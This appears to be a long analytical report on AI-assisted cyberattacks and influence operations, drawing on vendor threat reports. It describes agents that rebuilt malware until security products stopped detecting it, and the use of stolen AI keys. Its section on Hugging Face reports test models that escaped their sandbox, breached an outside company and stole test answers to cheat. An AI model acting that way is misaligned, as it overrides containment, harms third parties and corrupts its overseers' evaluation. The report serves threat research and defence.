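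The third attacker used a program called RAGE, which breaks into poorly protected servers and makes them mine cryptocurrency. AI appears to have written much of the program, and a DeepSeek model advised the attacker on running the network of hijacked machines. This kind of crime earns money from many machines at once, so one failed break-in hardly matters.

### Workers who depended on a model

North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities and uses their salaries to fund its weapons programmes. Each worker has to keep an employer satisfied for weeks or months, so they can't succeed by volume alone. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them seemed unable to write code, fix bugs or write professional messages without Claude. Yet they had passed technical interviews and were delivering work their employers accepted, in some cases apparently at Fortune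 500 companies.

The workers mostly asked for help with ordinary programming. About 61% of the activity involved building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers. Anthropic judged that about 80% of the use was consistent with the workers already having jobs. In examples Anthropic recreated from the activity, workers asked how to use Outlook and what a smiley face in a message meant.

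Workers who can't write basic code can hardly check whether Claude's code is any good. But colleagues who knew what the code was supposed to do reviewed it and complained about faults, and the workers used Claude to understand the complaints and respond to them. The employer was in effect paying to have the model's work checked.

The workers and the FortiGate attacker both depended on a model to make up for skills they lacked, but only the workers received detailed corrections. A company wants its new programmer to succeed, so it explains what went wrong. An attacker who fails to get into a well-defended network learns only that access was denied.

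Anthropic inferred this dependence from the workers' requests, but a competent, lazy programmer might also ask Claude to do everything. The very basic questions make it more likely that at least some of the workers could not do the work themselves. Those who could would have had less reason to use Claude, so they would be less likely to appear in its logs. The report therefore shows that people with few skills could hold such jobs, but not what share of North Korea's remote workers they made up.

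North Korea used to train these workers for years at its leading universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic thinks models have removed that limit, and that one person can now probably hold several jobs at once. A worker who loses one job still has the others and can use the model to apply for more.

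## Intrusions that run for long periods without instructions

Checking an agent's work takes time, so operators have a reason to hand over the checking too. GTG-1002's agents had to wait for a person several times in each attack. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), by September 2026 Anthropic was describing agents that worked for hours or days with little supervision, and people were often overseers who set up the workflow, picked targets and reviewed results. A program could check much of the work they left unattended.

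### Agents that rebuilt detected malware

Anthropic found GTG-20006's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts.

Espionage groups usually write their own malware and use it until security products can recognise it, then have to spend time writing a new version. GTG-20006 gave this work to agents, which monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use. Other workflows registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them.

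In these workflows, the person mainly edited "skills", instruction files that Claude Code loads for particular kinds of task. GTG-2002 had put its general guidance in one file, whereas GTG-20006 had files for separate jobs. The person still chose the targets, while the agents decided how to alter the malware and when it was ready.

They could do this alone because the test, which checked whether a security product flagged a file, was automatic. Malware that passes can still be caught, since defenders may notice what it does on a network. Anthropic wrote that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders produce them.

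### Scheduled agents in Hunan

Anthropic believes GTG-10007's operators live in Changsha, in Hunan province, China. Two were undergraduates at a local university, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations.

The operation's thirteen most independent agents ran on a schedule, downloading material from social media and websites, including public US military pages. Another program summarised and scored the material and sent digests to a portal. Nobody had to start or watch a run. However, much of the material was public, so this part of the operation was more like press monitoring than a break-in.

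The group's research into software flaws was more dangerous. Agents took apart the software of network devices, suggested where it might be vulnerable, wrote code to attack it and tested the code on copies in a lab. They kept revising until an attack worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about) in a month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed several new flaws in a major security product.

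A third workflow searched the internet for exposed systems. The operators set the limits of the search by choosing which sectors it started with, and the agents found particular systems within those limits. Each round's findings added targets for the next. The operators mostly developed the workflows and used their output, but took part directly when there was a network to break into.

### General goals for ShinyHunters' agents

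The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, often gave their agents only a general goal and automated much of the search for victims. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Software then checked which ones worked and posted those to a Telegram group. These credentials, and others collected from GitHub, gave the affiliate a way into most of the organisations that affiliate is known to have breached.

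The affiliate chose targets differently from GTG-20006. The affiliate decided how to look for victims, and the victims were largely whichever organisations had been careless. In one case the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

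People still decided how to make money from the thefts. They put stolen data on a public website to pressure a victim to pay, and the French-speaking affiliate was building a shop for stolen card details. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from two companies they had extorted.

The affiliates also stole their victims' AI keys and used one to run attacks for about three weeks. The agents' work was billed to the victim's account and looked as if it came from the victim. Operators who do this can leave agents running for a long time at almost no cost to themselves.

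### A hacktivist with 42 targets

GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026, and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-1002 had breached only a handful of about 30, but its targets included large technology companies and banks, which are probably better defended than a small party's website.

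The hacktivist chose the political cause and the kind of victim. A framework managed subagents that explored the targets, reviewed code and vetted findings from several AI models. The operation ran for a month and, like some of the ShinyHunters attacks, used stolen AI keys. It took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including information on party members and donors. The agents copied about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions.

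The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude made the political choice to expose these people. Claude let one person build a system that would otherwise have needed several programmers.

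Anthropic puts this campaign at the autonomous end of its range, but that label describes only parts of it. The hacktivist was sometimes closely involved, using Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites.

### The decisions people kept

Anthropic attached two caveats to its findings about autonomy. The first is that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets. One likely reason is that no automatic test can show whether an embassy is worth spying on, because that depends on what the operator wants.

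At least one case is a partial exception. The Chinese-speaking attacker described by Unit 42 worked alone and gave an agent a task through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from that session, though some may have been lost. The agent first looked for exposed copies of Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and found 84. It tried to break in, failed, and decided Langflow wasn't worth more effort.

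The agent then chose targets for the attack the person had decided on. It compared ten families of software and picked n8n, a workflow program, partly because an attack on it was popular on GitHub. A search showed 25,209 exposed copies in China. The agent sampled about 100 addresses, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but it couldn't get in because the forms it needed required a login.

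When the operator let the agent choose, all its attempts failed. Working by hand, the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent also exposed the operation by starting a file server in the wrong folder, which is how Unit 42 got the logs. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to succeeding, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

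Anthropic's second caveat is that a more autonomous operation is not necessarily a more severe one, since people directed every step of some of the worst breaches. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the damage depends on many other things, such as what the victim has to lose. GTG-20006, whose operator kept control of targeting, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. GTG-10007's thirteen agents needed no supervision, but much of what they collected was already public.

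Autonomy still affects who gets attacked, because it can make it profitable to attack companies that were once too small to bother with. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of earning $2,000, or $200 on average. A criminal who needs $1,000 of skilled labour for each attempt loses $800 on average, but one who uses an agent costing $25 makes $175. With many such companies, total harm could rise a lot even if the worst single case gets no worse.

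### Attack software that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own orchestration software. Less than a year later, Anthropic found several operations running on public frameworks such as PentAGI, or on software derived from them. The hacktivist used one, and so did GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies.

GTG-50020, a criminal, used an open-source platform whose agents worked without supervision to test websites and exploit the flaws they found. The criminal also attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly to each company. The goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

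Many of these tools also have legitimate uses. HexStrike AI connects language models to about 150 security tools, and its developer, Mohammad Osama, said he meant it for defenders, researchers and people who test security with permission. Attackers also began using it, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. Security testers and criminals need much the same software, so it would be hard to publish a good tool for testers that criminals couldn't use.

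Google has also seen criminals set up quickly. CyberInsider reported that one financially motivated actor used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. An operator who builds the software from scratch may need to attack several targets before it saves any time, but one who can set it up in six hours could save time on the first. Stealing passwords is simpler than a full espionage campaign, so a group like GTG-1002 would probably need longer to set up.

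Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts and concluded that orchestration had replaced technical skill as the difference between high-risk and low-risk actors. Orchestration may soon be a poor way to tell them apart too, because attackers can download public frameworks that provide it.

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, goes further and argues that the tools now determine how attackers work. Tenable compared three unrelated actors, found their capabilities strikingly similar, and attributed this to the free software they used. One was the lone attacker in Unit 42's report, who used a framework called Hermes Agent. Another combined Hermes Agent with a second open-source project, OpenClaw, to attack Taiwan's government in July 2026.

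The agents in the Taiwan attack started from one government portal. Within four days, they had mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and taken more than 2,564 personnel records. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, called it "near-autonomous rather than completely independent", because people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework.

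The lone attacker's agent used the same framework but didn't break into any of its targets. The targets were different, but the contrast suggests the software matters less to the result than Tenable implies. An operator still has to configure it, point it at something vulnerable and give it a goal it can reach.

It is also unclear how many of the targets in Taiwan were chosen by people. Tenable writes that the agents decided when to expand into new sectors, and the operation spread to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Analysts treated this sequence of targets as a sign of Chinese involvement because it matched China's known intelligence priorities. If the agents chose the sequence themselves, it is weaker evidence of what any government wanted.

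The frameworks have continued to spread. In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that attackers had used another open-source framework, Cairn, to autonomously break into semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations.

### Break-ins without step-by-step direction

The security company Sysdig uses the term "agentic threat actor" for an operator who uses an AI agent to carry out attacks, with no person making decisions at each step. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, explains that such attacks can be recognised because the agent doesn't pause, whereas a person directing a model leaves noticeable breaks while they think.

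Sysdig's first example was an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into an internet-facing copy of marimo, a programming notebook, through a known flaw and found two cloud credentials there. The attacker used these to get a key for another server, then copied an internal database from that server. The attack took a little over an hour, and the last stage took 113 seconds.

Clark (2026) argued in *AI agent at the wheel* that an agent improvised the last stage of the intrusion. The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that would help a program read it. The attacker found a password in one step and used it in a later one. A stray comment in Chinese read "See what else we can do". Commands also arrived from six internet addresses faster than a person could plausibly have typed them.

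Clark also pointed out that the attacker copied a table called "credential" although nothing on the server showed what the database was for. He thought the agent had guessed the name from general knowledge of such applications. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier, so the agent may have read the name there. That explanation would still fit his main conclusion, since a script written in advance would have needed either the names of the tables to copy or rules for choosing them.

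The evidence is much stronger for those 113 seconds than for the whole hour. Clark's timeline shows a 48-minute gap between the end of the first session and the first use of a stolen cloud credential. By Morin's test, a gap like that could be a sign that a person was involved. Clark suggested the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, which a person or a program could have done.

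The human plan in this case mostly has to be inferred. Someone presumably set up the agent and decided to target exposed notebooks, and the route from the notebook to the cloud credentials followed a pattern Sysdig had seen in earlier attacks. Clark summed up the change by saying that "attackers replace their scripts with AI". Unlike someone writing a script, an agent's operator does not have to anticipate what the agent will find.

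A month later Sysdig found what it called the first agentic ransomware. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes it as automated database extortion. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. Clark told CyberScoop that when a login failed, the agent found the cause and tried a corrected version 31 seconds later. He said the model's own decisions had driven the attack "end-to-end", but that a person had chosen the victim, supplied the servers and pointed the agent at its target. The agent used a database password that it hadn't found during the attack, so a person had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in.

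The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note, but it never saved the decryption key, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). This mistake made the attack more harmful to the victim, who could not have recovered the data even by paying. A careful criminal might have noticed the missing key before encrypting anything, since victims have little reason to pay if they can't get their data back.

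### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody meant to harm Hugging Face, so this wasn't misuse, but it is a useful comparison because people supplied much less of the plan than in any of the criminal cases.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had tested the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can attack software. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online.

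OpenAI's models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. They used stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws to get into its production database and take the answers. People did only the first of the five jobs in an operation, choosing the goal, which was to solve a set of exercises. The models broke it into tasks, picked an outside company as a target and used what they stole to cheat on the test. Nobody checked the results in time, and OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

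This is closer than the criminal cases to the danger Carlsmith described. The models gained network access and passwords that nobody wanted them to have, because these were useful for the task. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test, which would mean they weren't seeking power for any larger purpose. The company stood to benefit from that explanation, but it also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, to assess the models' behaviour.

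The models' planning is also harder to credit to a person than the planning in the Mexican campaign or GTG-1002's attacks. The researchers had asked for complex attacks within the test but hadn't suggested leaving it, and the models reached Hugging Face without a cheat sheet or an approval gate. They had to work across two companies' networks that nobody had described to them, and some of the flaws they used were new. They may still have done this by combining familiar methods, which would fit the view that models plan by approximate retrieval.

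When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it did not know where the attack had come from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run "end to end" by an autonomous agent system, and the company reported it to law enforcement. Even after using AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff assumed that an attacker was behind the agents. Sysdig's researchers also worked from the victim's side in the marimo case. Records from that side can show that an agent chose the steps, but they may not show what a person had told it to do or whether anyone had wanted the attack.

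## Influence campaigns with human editors and AI-written content

People are usually more involved in influence operations than in the most autonomous intrusions. They have to decide what the audience should believe and put the message in front of that audience. Models now do much of the writing and sometimes part of the planning.

### From the client's aim to the published post

These campaigns usually begin with a person deciding the message. In a small campaign in Kenya, Anthropic found that one person had settled the political message before using Claude to write tweets. Some tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The person supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts that had to look like the spontaneous opinions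 of ordinary Kenyans. The person also used the same template to advertise shops.

Larger operations have more stages. Across the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, people and models typically divided them like this:

| Stage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Chose the cause, the target and the talking points | Drafted plans and manuals in some cases |
| Personas | Chose which groups to imitate | Invented names, biographies and opinions |
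| Writing | Supplied source material and edited | Wrote, translated and rewrote |
| Timing | Set quotas and schedules | Occasionally decided which posts to react to |
| Distribution | Obtained accounts, outlets and airtime | Wrote posting software and pitches to editors |
| Measurement | Reported results to clients or superiors | Built dashboards and polished the reports |

Before language models, a big influence operation needed a large staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, or two to three per person, at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But in *The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo (2020) put the agency's tweets between 2014 and 2017 at more than 9 million, or over 40,000 a week,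 so the figure of 1,000 probably covers only part of its output.

In Bangladesh, one person with a custom program and 29 Claude accounts produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Each run of the program requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, so about 100 runs would have produced that total. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube. The person chose the party, its enemies and the audience, rural voters who read little, but did not need writers.

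### OpenAI's cases of 2024

The five operations that OpenAI disrupted in early 2024 used models mostly to write and translate. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and an Israeli company called STOIC ran the fifth. OpenAI named one of the Russian groups Bad Grammar because its English was so poor. According to OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the group used a model to debug code for posting on Telegram and then to write short political comments, which at least a dozen Telegram accounts posted.

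Some operators also used models to fake conversations between strangers by writing replies to their own posts. STOIC's accounts posted short texts about the war in Gaza, and a second set of its accounts replied with texts from the same model. The Chinese network Spamouflage did the same in an attack on a dissident.

All five campaigns mixed AI-written text with older material, such as human-written posts and memes copied from the internet. OpenAI reported that the models let operators publish more, with fewer language mistakes, but it saw no sign that more real people responded.

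At this stage, people still decided where and when to post. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) noted that by October 2024 some operators had set up multi-stage systems that analysed social media posts and replied to them.

### A model that decided when to engage

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to decide how fake accounts should respond to real people's posts. The service ran over 100 of these accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and its operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings. Claude judged each post against the persona and the client's aims, then decided whether the account should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it. Claude wrote the comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed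 the resulting images.

The clients still chose the strategy, which was to promote or undermine European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025). But Claude coordinated the accounts as well as writing for them. It made the tactical decision of whether to react to a particular post, which a person running 100 accounts could hardly do thousands of times a day.

The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. This figure counts the people the accounts approached and doesn't show how many replied or changed their minds. Nothing the service posted went viral. Anthropic thought the operator preferred long-term contact to viral success, and the accounts mostly expressed moderate opinions. That approach would make sense for an operator who wanted the accounts to survive, but an unsuccessful service might look much the same from outside.

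### A refused plan against a Japanese politician

In mid-October 2025 the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who went on to become Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a plan with six parts, as OpenAI reported in February 2026:

- post and amplify negative comments about her;
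- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents;
- stir up anger about the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right sympathies;
- turn attention to American tariffs and away from China;
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped responding. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI found one of them on several websites, along with memes attacking Takaichi. ChatGPT didn't appear to have produced any of this material.

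One of the campaign's YouTube channels dated from 27 October, so the refusal can't have delayed the launch by more than about two weeks. It may have caused no delay, because the user had asked for improvements to an existing plan and the organisation had its own staff and other models. According to the user's reports, one province alone had 300 people working on influence operations.

OpenAI's report also describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The same user outlined options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious of these projects had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI mentions no refusal in this case, and it found no sign of the proposed activity on the ground.

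The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. By late November no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art website Pixiv had 108 views. The user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In another update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit across over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

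The same organisation may have done more damage by harassing individuals, which can silence them without persuading any readers. The user described filing thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo, a Chinese critic of the government who posts on X, and creating dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account and that searches for his name brought up impostors, though it could not prove that the complaints were the cause.

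### Human editors and an AI newsdesk

By September 2026 Anthropic had described nine influence operations. In several of them, people already ran a system for producing and publishing stories, which the company called a newsdesk, and they used Claude in it as a writer or sub-editor (someone who corrects articles and writes headlines).

Anthropic found four such accounts supplying Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them, which made a single claim look as if several newsrooms had confirmed it. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster used Claude to write on-screen captions, voiceovers and headlines.

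In one state-media case, Claude checked claims more carefully than the operator did. It marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's reports because false information could waste their time, but a propagandist doesn't have that reason to want accuracy.

Other operations had several layers of editors. A network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, passed material from correctors to managers and had a committee approve it. In No Bell, OpenAI's name for a Russian campaign aimed at Africa, the ChatGPT user pasted in a manager's edits and detailed feedback in Russian. These reviews resemble the approval steps in an intrusion, but the editors mainly checked whether a text followed the political line and sounded human. Several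 operators removed dashes from finished articles because readers associate them with AI.

Operators kept much of their editorial policy in standing files, like the one GTG-2002 used for extortion. An operator whom Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials gave Claude a persona called Deadshot and a master file. In hundreds of sessions, the file set the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator used this setup to run about 300 fake influencer accounts, profile members of the European Parliament and write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

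The Iranian opposition network stored its rules, including banned words, approved sources and instructions for managing accounts, in the memory of a shared AI agent. Anyone who opened the agent got the same rules, so people producing content did not have to coordinate or even know of one another. Like the Mexican attacker's cheat sheet, these rules contained much of the human planning.

Sometimes, though, a model helps the person write these files. Three Iranian state institutions had Claude draft campaign plans, operating manuals and schemes for timing their posts. The institutions took their overall purpose from an existing state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty. Claude's manuals supplied the tactical steps, and Anthropic thought this planning would otherwise have required a fully staffed office.

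### Radio Lengo Songo

The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, unlike most of the others, had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM in Bangui, the capital. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation by the All Eyes on Wagner project. Anthropic believes the operator was the local media coordinator for Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over.

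The station presented Claude's pro-Russian and anti-French scripts as the work of local journalists. The operators also offered places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster, which gave their material a more official outlet.

Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a procedure for dismissing people after three warnings. When Claude pointed out that a criterion for scoring staff was politically biased, the operator relabelled it and kept it. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

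The refusal may have protected the people whose names it kept out of the broadcasts, but the broadcasts continued. Claude's work was routine enough that a competent local journalist could have done all of it. The operator benefited because one foreigner could produce a daily news service in a local voice, and there was an outlet to broadcast it.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020. The scale measures how far a message spreads from where the operator first plants it, and spread into a new community counts as a breakout.

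| Category | How far the message spreads | AI-assisted operation with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | LKM Company's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Rybar network |
| Four | Mainstream media | Radio Lengo Songo |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
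| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases discussed here |

Nimmo chose to measure spread because outsiders can observe it while an operation is still running. They usually can't observe changes in opinion, and may not know what the operator wanted. In May 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo could not tell whether the agency had wanted a crowd, in which case it did poorly, or violence, in which case it failed.

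A high rating means that a message had the opportunity to influence people, but it may not have done so. A politician, for example, may repeat a false story only to reject it. The ratings also depend on who applies them. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi campaign in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition, a campaign that appears on several platforms without a breakout belongs in Category Two. Broadcasting on a station the operation controls isn't a breakout either, but Radio Lengo Songo's rating is easier to defend because other local news outlets carried its stories.

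The scale also misses operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues for a new framework that would cover community integration and individual conversations between people and AI. The Iranian opposition network, for example, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him and talk to his contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. Anthropic rated the network Category Two, but that rating reflects very little of the danger to a person inside Iran who confides in such an account.

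### Who reached real people

None of the five operations of 2024 rose above Category Two. In 2026, Anthropic found that most of the content it identified still drew little or no real engagement, partly because it had stopped some operations before they could build an audience. The widest reach came through state media, including FM and shortwave radio and satellite and global television. These outlets already had audiences, so their reach doesn't measure what Claude added. The texts that Anthropic could match to published material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast.

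In the Rybar network, OpenAI was able to compare the reach of tweets generated from the same prompt. The prompt produced seven tweets, and six different X accounts posted six of them. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Follower count can't be the whole explanation, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views, and the tweets were not identical. But the operator could not have predicted these results by reading the tweets.

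OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two campaigns that got their material into established media. The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. It also generated social media comments about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, as CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reported. The operation used OpenAI's models for both, on much the same subject, but did better when real editors published its work.

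The Russian campaign, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, was the first the company had placed in Category Five. It ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose employees in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. CNA reported that politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly because of the campaign. In one case, the campaign fed tensions between Ukraine and Poland, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

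Yet AI seems to have written little of what Dark Clark published. The deceived employees produced most of the centre's original content. In most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators may have used another company's model, which OpenAI could not have seen. Even so, the highest-rated operation owed much of its credibility to the employees it had deceived.

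### Whether AI improved a real campaign

Threat reports rarely show what an operation was like before it used AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) does so for DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

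The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After DC Weekly began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its more active period before the change, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. The comparison excludes the two slower months just before the change, which would have made the increase look larger.

The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible whichever period the articles came from. AI therefore seems to have increased output without making the average article more or less convincing.

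Some of the increase may have had other causes. The operators changed their sources at the same time, from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit to Fox News and Russian state media, and they may have hired people or spent more money. The survey also guaranteed each article a reader, unlike publication online. DC Weekly's routine news seems mainly to have made the site look genuine so that it could spread more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one that accused Ukraine's president of buying yachts.

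An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), measured what a person could add to a model's writing. It surveyed 8,221 Americans about six claims from real Russian or Iranian propaganda and compared the original articles with ones written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
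| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without those that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts a fluent speaker had edited | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

Agreement rose by about two percentage points when a person read the 18 unedited GPT-3 articles and threw out two that failed to make their point. The figure for the best articles probably exaggerates what an editor could do, because the researchers used the survey results to identify them. A propagandist would have to guess which articles were most convincing or pay for a survey. GPT-3 is also very old, and a newer model's articles may need less editing.

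### Errors that nobody notices

An intruder's agent learns within seconds that a password is wrong, and the agents that rebuilt GTG-20006's malware could keep trying until it passed a test. Influence campaigns have no comparable test of whether a post changed anyone's mind. An operator can quickly see that a post has no views, but a post with thousands of views may have persuaded nobody.

Opinion polls could in principle provide one, but small effects need very large polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* between two polls, at the usual 5% significance level, each poll needs roughly this many people, where *p* is the share who hold the opinion:

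2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × 7.84 ÷ *d*²

If a campaign raised support for a policy from 50% to 51%, polls taken before and after would each need about 39,000 people to detect the change reliably. Even then, a change in the news might have caused the rise. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measuring influence requires a comparison with what people would probably have done without the campaign. Almost no operators could make that comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't either.

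Operators also distort the measurements of their own results. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a platform for Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard could then report views that the platform itself had generated. In the Iranian campaign that invented Western journalists, internal reports seem to have inflated the results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. A client who pays for influence has much less to inspect than a spy chief, who can ask to see the stolen files.

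A human editor is therefore a weaker safeguard in an influence campaign than in an intrusion. The editor can correct the language and enforce the political line, but usually doesn't know whether the text will persuade anyone. But failed posts do the campaign little harm. A mistake on a firewall can lock an intruder out, whereas if 49,850 posts are ignored, the other 150 can still spread.

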